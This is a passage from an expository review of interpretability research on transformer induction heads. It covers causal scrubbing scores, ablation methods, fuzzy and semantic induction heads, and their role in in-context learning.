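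The intact model had a loss of 0.160 nats on this sample. When the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on the other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The typical probability of the right token therefore fell from about 0.85 to about 0.81. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it restores:

*loss recovered = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)*

where *L* is the loss after scrubbing. Despite the percentage sign, this is not a true fraction, because a hypothesis can score below 0% or above 100%.

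The standard description includes three claims about the inputs to an induction head. The head's queries depend only on the current token, read directly from the residual stream. Its keys depend only on the previous-token head, which always supplies the token one place back. Its values, the information it copies from the positions it attends to, depend only on the tokens at those positions, also read directly from the residual stream. Causal scrubbing tested each claim separately and recovered 90% of the loss for values, 79% for keys, and only 51% for queries.

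All three together recovered 35%, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. The separate shares multiply to about 36%, as if the errors compounded independently. Scherlis's earlier test gave 65%, but it checked only where the head attends.

### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for what they had scrubbed away. The table gives the loss recovered at each stage.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
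|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads and scrubs the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The average effect of the first-layer heads matters because many of them attend partly to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The copy is predictable, so an induction head can learn to read it along with the original. Other first-layer heads attend partly to the previous token and add a transformed copy of that. The researchers let the induction heads use these copies, but took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text, so that only the average effect of the first-layer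 heads could help.

Next, they let the queries and keys use three consecutive tokens instead of one. In the "Dursley" example, both "D" and "urs" match their earlier occurrences, which is better evidence that "ley" will follow than a match on "urs" alone. Three was the smallest number of tokens that captured nearly all of the effect. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram, which includes a head that attends to several recent tokens.

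The remaining problem was three first-layer heads that often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", one of them attended to all the earlier copies of the word. The input to first-layer heads is only the tokens themselves, so attending to another copy of a token produces the same output as attending to the current one. But the copies are in different places in every text, so when the researchers took the attention pattern from another text, these heads attended to the wrong words. Leaving them and the previous-token head completely intact raised the score to 91%.

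Redwood's researchers nevertheless preferred a hypothesis that scored 86%. A hypothesis that treats everything as relevant automatically recovers 100% but explains nothing. Leaving four heads intact had made the earlier hypothesis more like this one, because the induction heads could use whatever they had gathered from anywhere in the text. In the final version, the researchers instead claimed that the three duplicate-seeking heads act as if they always attended to their own position, and scrubbed any difference from this. The score for queries fell by one point. Most of the overall loss came from the keys, where the researchers had again replaced the previous-token head with its average behaviour.

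Redwood's introduction to these experiments gives the final figure as 89%, but the main results and the summary give 86%. The higher figure comes from a refinement in an appendix, which accounts for the fact that the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers listed several such exceptions, including positions after "a" or "an", and took each attention pattern from a position of the same type, exceptional or ordinary. This raised the figure for the keys to 94% and the total to 89%.

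In this model, an induction head compares about three recent tokens with the tokens before each earlier position. It reads these tokens directly and through several first-layer heads. The previous-token head is the most important of several sources for the keys.

### The same heads on all tokens

Redwood's researchers had chosen tokens that favoured induction, and they noted that scores fell when they used every token. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, report a fuller test of this kind, also from Redwood and on a model of the same design. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts and measured the change in loss separately at each token:

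*share explained = 1 − (average |change in loss| under the hypothesis) / (average |change in loss| without the induction heads)*

The vertical bars mean that an unexpected improvement also counts as an error. On this measure the standard description scored 28.2%. Adding the copies made by other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches over three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The shares for queries, keys and values in the standard description multiply to only 17%, so the multiplication that worked in the earlier experiment does not hold in general.

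To find what was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the individual tokens where their hypothesis did worst. Many were repeats of earlier words, such as "Newport", in places where induction would not predict them. They proposed that one of the two heads also performs "parroting", which means attending to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and raising their probability. This resembles the crude copying that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. When they added parroting to the hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the score rose to 73.5%.

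The head therefore copies both with and without matching the preceding token. The standard description covers only copying with a match.

### Can a bad explanation pass?

The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable causal scrubbing is. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss was generally higher the further the proposed order was from the real one.

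Other hypotheses passed when they should not have. One program compared 1/*x₀* with 1/*x₁*, but the hypothesis that it compared *x₀* with *x₁* directly got a perfect score, because the two comparisons always agree for positive numbers and the hypothesis did not specify the intermediate steps. More seriously, a hypothesis that predicted the wrong outputs could pass if scrubbing improved the results on some inputs and worsened them on others, so that the changes cancelled in the average.

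Induction heads can produce this kind of cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A hypothesis that damages induction therefore gets a lower loss on "Jazz", which can offset a higher loss elsewhere. Redwood's 2022 score allows this offset because it averages the losses before comparing them. The later measure prevents it by comparing the losses token by token.

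Redwood researcher Buck Shlegeris defended averaging in the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*. He did not think an explanation of why a network performs well should have to reproduce those of its errors that are effectively random interference between its parts. He also suggested a version of the test in which an opponent chooses the most damaging substitutions the hypothesis allows. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would catch their main counterexamples.

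Redwood Research had already listed some related weaknesses. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores circuits suppressing a behaviour, because removing their influence improves performance wherever the behaviour gives the right answer.

All these flaws make a hypothesis look better than it is. They are reasons to doubt that the refined account is 86% right, but not reasons to think that a description that scored 35% is better than its score suggests.

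A different objection, about the test itself, would help the standard description. In the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), one participant argues that every ablation puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state. Substituting an activation from another text can introduce misleading information or upset two heads that normally cancel each other out. Some of the missing 65% of performance might then be damage from the test. Another participant replies that if scrubbing causes errors, the simplest reason is that the explanation is wrong. The refinements support this reply, since the researchers recovered most of the missing performance by adding specific sources of information while keeping the same kind of substitution.

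### What counts as a good score

It is harder to say how bad 35% is. A few months after publication, one of the Redwood researchers wrote in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing* that they most regretted thinking they could interpret such figures: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. Scores of 20% or 50% could mean that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors, or that it was too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether people could use them for something else, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

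Scores for other explanations give some sense of scale. Redwood also scrubbed an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation's three main claims together recovered 72%. When Variengien scrubbed the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which he had helped discover, the model kept 22% of its original preference for the correct name. The result varied so much between prompts that he was unsure how to interpret it. He still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of connections to examine, but concluded that many other connections mattered too.

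Low scores are therefore not unique to induction heads, but they are not inevitable either. A commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* reported that existing explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Neel Nanda welcomed the method but worried that its standard for a genuine circuit was too high.

Published circuits can also include unnecessary connections. *Causal Scrubbing* mainly exposes omissions, but *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to known circuits and found two that approximated the model almost as well with 20% of their connections removed.

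### Zero and mean ablation can disagree

Redwood's researchers distrusted zero and mean ablation, so they substituted activations from other inputs. They wanted to test whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the model could work without that component.

A network may normally rely on one component but switch to a backup when that component's output is zero. Setting the output to zero then activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and the component looks unimportant. Substituting the component's output from another input instead gives the network wrong information without activating the backup, so performance falls. The handwriting experiments showed that redundancy among induction heads is common enough to make this a practical concern.

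In 2026, an independent researcher studied Google's language model Gemma-2-2B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of a few learned features. One feature in layer 12 became active when a word or phrase occurred for a second time. To find out which attention head caused this activity, the researcher removed the layer's heads one at a time. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the feature's activity.

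| Head | Output set to zero | Output set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

With zero ablation, head 3 seemed to drive the feature, and the researcher had half drafted an account of a circuit with one head and one feature. With mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly increased the feature's activity, and removing any single head changed it by no more than about 14%. Head 6 mattered most for the model's copying accuracy but was not the feature's main driver under either method.

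This is probably because none of the model's heads ever output exactly zero during training. Mean ablation removes only the head's variation, though it too can create a state that never occurs naturally. Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree. Removing head 6 with either method reduced another feature, related to repeated phrasing, by about 30%. The researcher did not try Redwood's kind of substitution, and studied only one layer of one model.

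This result complicates comparisons between studies. Saldaña Ulloa used zero ablation on GPT-2 small, and Wang used mean ablation. Their results probably differ mainly because Wang removed more heads at once, but their figures are still not directly comparable.

### Anomaly or refinement?

An anomaly has to be unexpected, and the low score for the standard description does not seem to have surprised some of the researchers who had worked on the 2022 induction-head paper. When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them and asked them to guess the result, their guesses were roughly right. This evidence is informal, since Redwood did not publish the guesses, but it suggests that the originators of the description already regarded the two-head circuit as a simplification. Elhage and colleagues had said that more complex versions were possible.

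The corrections also fitted easily into the existing account. The score rose by 51 points from the standard description to the preferred refinement. About 14 of these points came from matching three tokens instead of one, which changes the algorithm slightly. The other 37 came from additional routes by which the induction heads read the same tokens. The split would probably have differed if the researchers had made the changes in another order. They described every correction in terms of queries, keys, values and composition between layers, the vocabulary of the 2021 paper. Parroting is a larger departure, because it is a second behaviour in the same head and is unrelated to induction.

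On this evidence, Redwood's results were an ordinary refinement, like Clairaut's correction to the theory of the moon's motion. They did not affect the prefix-matching score, so researchers who had used that score to find induction heads and time their formation did not have to withdraw their findings. But Redwood's results made it harder to justify inferring the simple two-head mechanism from a head's behaviour in a large model. If that mechanism recovers about a third of the loss in a two-layer model, it is unlikely to fully explain a head in a model with MLPs and dozens of layers.

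Some of the people involved drew a harsher conclusion. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant denies that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". That participant first suggests that the hypothesis might explain less than 1% of what happens in such a head. When asked what this means, the sceptical side guesses that 10% to 20% of the loss would survive if simple induction code replaced the heads. Nanda answers that the 2021 paper found induction as one term in the heads' mathematics and never showed that they do nothing else. He regards the heads as evidence that language models contain more understandable structure than they might have, though less than a strong optimist would hope for.

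The two sides largely agree about the measurements but disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. The sceptics want explanations of large models to recover about 99% of performance. They argue that losing as little as 2% could turn GPT-4 into GPT-3.5, which would leave out the abilities that raise safety concerns. Nanda doubts that anyone needs so much. He cites a head in GPT-2 small as the best current example, where researchers could explain 77% of the effect, or 30% to 40% with a more specific hypothesis. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the dialogue, observes that even for single behaviours, circuit research doesn't reach 99% with explanations that are meaningfully small.

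By 2023 the induction head had not become a shared standard for judging explanations, since people who knew the case well could draw opposite conclusions from the same 35% figure. Redwood's researchers stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the test, and Shlegeris later said the results had persuaded them to leave. He also wrote that few people had built on the method, partly because it was tedious to implement and made their explanations look bad.

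## Heads that match similar tokens instead of identical ones

Elhage and colleagues described a head that looks for exact repeats, but large language models also use context that contains none. If a text gives a sentence in English and then in French, a model can use the English version to predict the French one, although the two share hardly any tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser rule, which they called fuzzy:

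[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

Here A* is similar to A, and B* is similar to B. Suppose that a text lists "dog, cat" and later reaches "chien", the French word for "dog". A fuzzy induction head would match "chien" to "dog", move on to "cat", and raise the probability of a similar word, such as the French "chat". Literal induction is the special case where A* is A and B* is B.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large models, and this argument needs the looser rule of matching similar tokens. A head that only copies can't translate "cat" as "chat" if "chat" hasn't appeared yet. The paper still defines an induction head by its literal copying of random tokens, then tries to show that some heads that meet this definition also follow the looser rule.

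### How one head could do both

The 2021 mechanism could match similar tokens without any new parts. In the ideal table of matching scores, identical tokens score 5 and all other pairs score 0. Suppose pairs of words with the same meaning scored 4 instead. In a text with one exact match, one near match and 20 other positions, the softmax would give the exact match a weight of about 0.67 and the near match about 0.24. Without the exact match, the near match would get about 0.73. The head would therefore copy mainly from exact matches when they are available, and from matches in meaning otherwise.

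Olsson and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why the same heads do both. The first is this kind of account, in which the head follows a general rule that reduces to copying when the text repeats itself. The second is that a head copies literally when it reads the tokens directly, and behaves more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which might, for example, represent an English word and its French translation in the same way. They could not yet test either suggestion in models with MLPs.

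### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

The evidence in the 2022 paper consists of three heads from a 40-layer model.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head repeats names and phrases from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, such as "a small son".

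Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head the same text in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation would come next, so its attention moved out of sequence where the languages differ in word order. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation, and they guessed that later layers complete the translation. Its copying score was 0.20, whereas a head with no preference for the token it attends to would score close to −1.

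For the pattern-matching head, they wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a number for the template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Even attention across the earlier lines would put about 25% there. (They list this head in layer 8 in their table of scores but place it in layer 26 in the text, so its depth is uncertain.)

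These results show where the heads attend and which tokens they promote, but not how the heads recognise a translation or a template. Olsson and colleagues called the examples anecdotal and rated them as evidence of plausibility only. They had searched for heads like these, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

### Aunts and rhymes

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic had a way to see what such a head is matching. Once a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool has split the vector at each position into features, the attention score splits into one term for every pair of features:

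*s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ)*

Here *fᵢ* and *aᵢ* are the direction and strength of a feature at the current position, and *gⱼ* and *bⱼ* are those of a feature at the earlier position. The full formula also has bias and error terms. The largest terms show which features contributed most to the head's attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its first example, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Before that, other heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", as previous-token heads do in the standard circuit.

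To test this account, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

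That example can't separate literal matching from matching by category, because any name that follows "Aunt" is the name of an aunt. A second text does better. It mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate contributions to the attention score:

- "Mary" at the current position interacted with "token after Mary" at the earlier one, which is literal induction.
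- "Name of an aunt or uncle" at the current position interacted with the same feature at the earlier one.

The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak, so the heads had not blended the two kinds of evidence into a single measure of similarity. If the two contributions had sizes 3 and 2, a single measure would require cross terms whose product was 6. The heads therefore do literal and fuzzy matching in parallel, and the results add. Kamath and colleagues warn that this is a great simplification, since they saw several other interactions at work. They also left the effect of word position out of their analysis.

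*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's behaviour across ordinary text, and uses it on the same model. The paper finds that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, others match opposites, others match "aunt" with "uncle", and others match the first item of one list with the first item of another.

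The head they examined most closely matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream", it attends from the later word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so this can't be literal induction. The largest term in the attention score pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then copies the line break exactly as a literal induction head's would, so all the fuzziness is in the QK circuit. The same head also performs literal induction on repeated text.

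This analysis reaches the head's internal workings, but only for a single pair of positions. Luger and colleagues did not trace the earlier head that carries information about the preceding text to the line break, or test their account by changing the features. A few examples may also mislead. In the same work, another head attends from the last three digits of a year to the year's first digit, and the head's feature interactions seemed to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

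Their findings also show a weakness in the usual test for induction heads. They scored each head by its average attention in ordinary text to the tokens that literal induction would pick out, and found that this score does not track fuzzy induction. The prefix-matching score has the same limitation because it is measured on random tokens, which have no rhymes or translations. A survey that uses either score will miss any fuzzy head that does not also copy literally.

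The link with depth may not hold in every model. In the 2022 examples, the translation head is in layer 7 of 40 and the literal copying head is in layer 21, which is the reverse of the order in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Choosing between several continuations

An exact match can also leave the continuation ambiguous. If a text mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, a simple induction head at the next "San" would promote both "Antonio" and "Francisco". Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied how heads favor one continuation over another in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*.

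The researchers took eight random tokens, fixed four different orders for them, and built long sequences by repeating the four orders at random, so the next token depended on which order was under way. In a harder version, the orders formed larger groups that also repeated. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from context. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Some induction heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive, learned to attend to what had followed that token in the order under way. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before.

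They then asked how the adaptive heads get information about the current order. For each head in a model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the head's output whether the current order was the same as the one before. The probes were over 90% accurate for several heads, which they named context-matching heads. One of these, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, is a previous-token head. When they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost completely lost its preference for the right ones. Removing all the context-matching heads sharply lowered the models' accuracy, while removing the same number of other heads lowered it much less. The researchers repeated part of this work on four other models.

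The ablation is good evidence that the two heads work together. It is less clear that they recognise a context as anything more than a run of identical tokens. With four random orders of eight tokens, two consecutive tokens identify the order about two-thirds of the time, and three do so about 95%. The heads could therefore solve the easier task by matching a longer run of identical tokens, as Redwood's researchers had found heads doing in a small model. Saanum and colleagues suggest that some context-matching heads allow such matches.

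Their test with ordinary sentences is harder to explain in this way. One prompt mentions New York and New Orleans, says that the writer loves southern cuisine, and ends with "visit New". No repeated phrase points to "Orleans". Across 32 such tests, adaptive heads attended more to the correct continuation, while the other induction heads showed no preference. The researchers measured only attention in these tests, however.

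Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in Mistral-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, as it read four novels. On average, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.7 times the attention usual for its distance, and a token that follows a two-token match gets 3.8 times. But the heads that copied best from distant text did not always copy from the longest match. In about a tenth of cases they were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, and the place they copied from usually shared none of the preceding words. For example, they completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin notes that little overlap was to be expected in these cases, because they were selected for the longest match having failed. The study did not remove any heads, so it describes only behaviour.

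Oskin also found that matching by meaning can fail at distances where exact matching still works, though this was measured in whole models and not in particular heads. When a question named a planted item by the same word as the text, models could usually answer it from very far back. When the question only described the item, such as asking about "the pet" when the text said "the cat", they were right at least nine times in ten if the item was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost never at 32,000 or 128,000.

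### Copying words and meanings

The rhyme head uses a fuzzy match but makes an exact copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

They searched four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a run of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens and the "w". The researchers scrambled the first half so that there was nothing left to copy, and restored one head's output from the intact prompt at the position just before the second "w". The concept-copying score is the average change in the probability of the word's second token:

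*score = P("ax" with the head restored) − P("ax" without it)*

An ordinary induction head at that position would promote "w". If restoring a head makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably carried the whole word. The token-copying score instead replaces the word with random tokens and measures the probability of the very next token.

The two scores were not correlated, and few heads scored among the highest on both. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. Before the word "windowpane", for example, token induction heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept induction heads attended to its last, "ane".

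The researchers tested each group by giving the models a list of ten words followed by a second list of translations, synonyms or antonyms. Removing the concept heads made the models worse at all three tasks but not at exact copying. Removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left the tasks that depend on meaning largely intact. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since either group of heads can copy them. The results for Pythia, one of the models, were less clear.

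When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from models that were supposed to copy a passage, the models began to paraphrase it. One rewrote a loop in Python code as a shorter expression that does the same thing. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury can lead a patient to read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

The concept heads' output does not seem to belong to any one language. The researchers took it from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of function-vector heads changed the language but kept the meaning.

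This is strong causal evidence about what the heads contribute, but it reveals little about how they find the right word. In the scoring test, the text before the word repeats exactly, so the heads could be matching identical tokens. The concept head also attends to the end of the word, which may be several tokens after the match. An earlier component would have to carry information about the match to that position, and the researchers did not identify one.

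In a later study, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the heads' OV matrices to examine what the heads copy. They added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the sum to the model's vectors for individual words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. Accuracy reached 80%, against 47% for the unprocessed vectors. The token heads' matrices worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. So the concept heads extract a word's meaning and the token heads extract its written form from the same vector.

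*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that differ more from the original induction heads. A semantic induction head attends to one word and raises the logit of a related word. For example, if a text mentions a pen for writing, the head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing". The current token does not have to match an earlier token.

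Ren and colleagues measured this in InternLM2-1.8B with a relation index, which applies when a head attends mainly to the first word of a related pair. The index is the share of the head's positive effect on the words seen so far that goes to the second word. For subjects and objects of verbs, the best heads scored close to 0.3, against less than 0.1 for unrelated words. Between 5 and 15 heads represented each of seven other relations, such as part and whole. To test these seven, the researchers replaced the related terms with single letters, so the heads could not have relied on associations memorised in training.

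Ren and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch, and many of these heads developed at about the time the model began to solve few-shot classification tasks. They inferred that the heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, but they did not remove any to check. The evidence concerns the heads' attention and output, and their link to in-context learning is a correlation.

### One mechanism or several?

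These heads may all run the 2021 algorithm on richer features, or the name "induction head" may now cover several mechanisms with similar effects. The first reading is hard to refute if stated loosely, because every attention head matches something with its QK circuit and passes on something with its OV circuit. Induction also requires the step that the previous-token head performs in the 2021 circuit. The table compares the variants on this point.

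| Heads | What they match | What they copy | Evidence for the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation head (Olsson and colleagues) | Words with the same meaning | A translation | Attention pattern only |
| Pattern-matching head (Olsson and colleagues) | Lines of the same type | A number | Attention pattern only |
| "Aunt" heads (Kamath and colleagues) | The same token, and the same category | The exact name | Traced to earlier heads on one prompt |
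| Rhyme head (Luger and colleagues) | Similar sounds | A line break | Visible in the features on one example |
| Adaptive heads (Saanum and colleagues) | The same token in the right context | The exact token | Partial, from removing an earlier head |
| Concept heads (Feucht and colleagues) | Identical tokens in the scoring test | The meaning of a word | Not traced |
| Semantic heads (Ren and colleagues) | No match required | A related word | None |

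The "aunt" and rhyme heads support the single mechanism best, since they choose which token to copy by a feature of what came before it. The semantic heads fit it worst, and the concept heads may or may not share it. Feucht and colleagues showed that removing one group of heads leaves the other group's work intact, but two separate groups could still use the same algorithm on different features. Some heads in Llama-2-7b attend both to next tokens and to the ends of words, and the researchers suggest that these may just copy the next "thing". In OLMo-2, some of the strongest concept heads had been token heads earlier in training, which also favours a common origin, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

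Researchers could test which reading is right by taking a head that copies both literally and fuzzily and removing only what the previous-token heads contribute to its keys. If a single mechanism produces both kinds of copying, both should fail. If fuzzy copying survives, the head must find its target another way, for instance by counting positions in two parallel lists.

Researchers can also compare the features that a head treats as equivalent. Luger and colleagues did this for a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions and also repeats other relevant material from the context. Its key matrix maps many unrelated features for "this is the relevant content" to nearly the same place. Their best guess is therefore that the head has one general behaviour, but they had looked at only a handful of examples. They found no such merging in the head that links the digits of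 years, where the features closest to a year feature were all about years. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* introduces a related method, which splits the space where queries and keys meet into parts that people can interpret, including parts for semantic categories. Applying this method to both literal and fuzzy heads could show whether they share any of these parts.

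### A likeness seen before anyone could show it

Olsson and colleagues saw translation as similar to copying before they could explain it. This fits Kuhn's account of how scientists extend an exemplar. In *Similarity Judgments and Exemplars*, Savojardo (2023) stresses that, on this account, scientists perceive a likeness before they have any explicit rule.

But Huygens began his solution by seeing that a real pendulum was like Galileo's point pendulums. Some work on fuzzy induction resembles this. Models tend to store a word's meaning at the end of the word, so Feucht and colleagues reasoned that a head that copies whole words should attend there, and they found heads that do. Kamath and colleagues looked for the two steps of the 2021 circuit in a much larger model and found both, in a form that nobody had derived from the small models.

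Elsewhere the likeness is an assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, says the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but "the core principle remains the same". So far, only researchers at the company that proposed the fuzzy rule have demonstrated this, and only for a few prompts in one large model. Translation was the example that made the rule attractive, but nobody has yet traced the match from one language to the other through the weights of a head.

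## How much of in-context learning induction heads account for

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They defined in-context learning as the token-loss difference, which they preferred to few-shot accuracy because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its case circumstantial and grades the evidence separately for each type of model. For each claim, the table gives the grade of the paper's strongest argument.

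| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the main evidence was that induction heads form during the phase change, when more than 75% of the final token-loss difference also develops. Olsson and colleagues warned that other mechanisms might form in the same period, so that figure may overstate the induction heads' share. They also argued that, because their measurements looked much the same from the smallest multi-layer models up to 13 billion parameters, it would be odd for a different mechanism to take over at some size without a visible change.

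### Removing heads from small models

The causal grades came mainly from ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model on 10,000 texts and recorded every attention weight. They then reran the model with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to use the recorded weights. Removing a head could therefore change what later heads copied but not where they attended. As a result, this method attributes little of the effect to previous-token heads, which help mainly by influencing where induction heads attend.

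Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removing the head made the difference larger. This reflects a weakness of the measure, which can increase even when the model gets worse. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at the 50th token but by only 0.2 at the 500th, where the model can use the context to make up for part of the damage. The token-loss difference grows by 0.1 nats, even though the model is worse at both positions.

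Ablation works well in attention-only models because all their in-context learning has to come from the heads, whose contributions to the logits add up, apart from some rescaling. MLPs make the results harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied only on the head's typical output, or it can seem harmless because the MLP works almost as well with another head. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite of the usual effect, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

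"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not include these ablations for its large models because of the compute required. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test takes more computation, so the total compute grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. Testing a model 1,000 times larger would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

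Ablating only the highest-scoring heads takes much less compute. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did this in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

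They measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. If the question was "mango shark", no example could begin with "mango", so matching identical words was not enough. A harder version had four labels. The table shows percentage accuracy.

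| Model and task | Examples | Intact | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 10 | 91.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 10 | 88.1 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
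| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 95.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova used a more precise intervention. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In the fruit task, for example, a head at a fruit token could no longer attend to the animals that had come after earlier fruits. In Llama-3-8B, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. The heads' contribution to these tasks therefore seems to depend on fuzzy induction.

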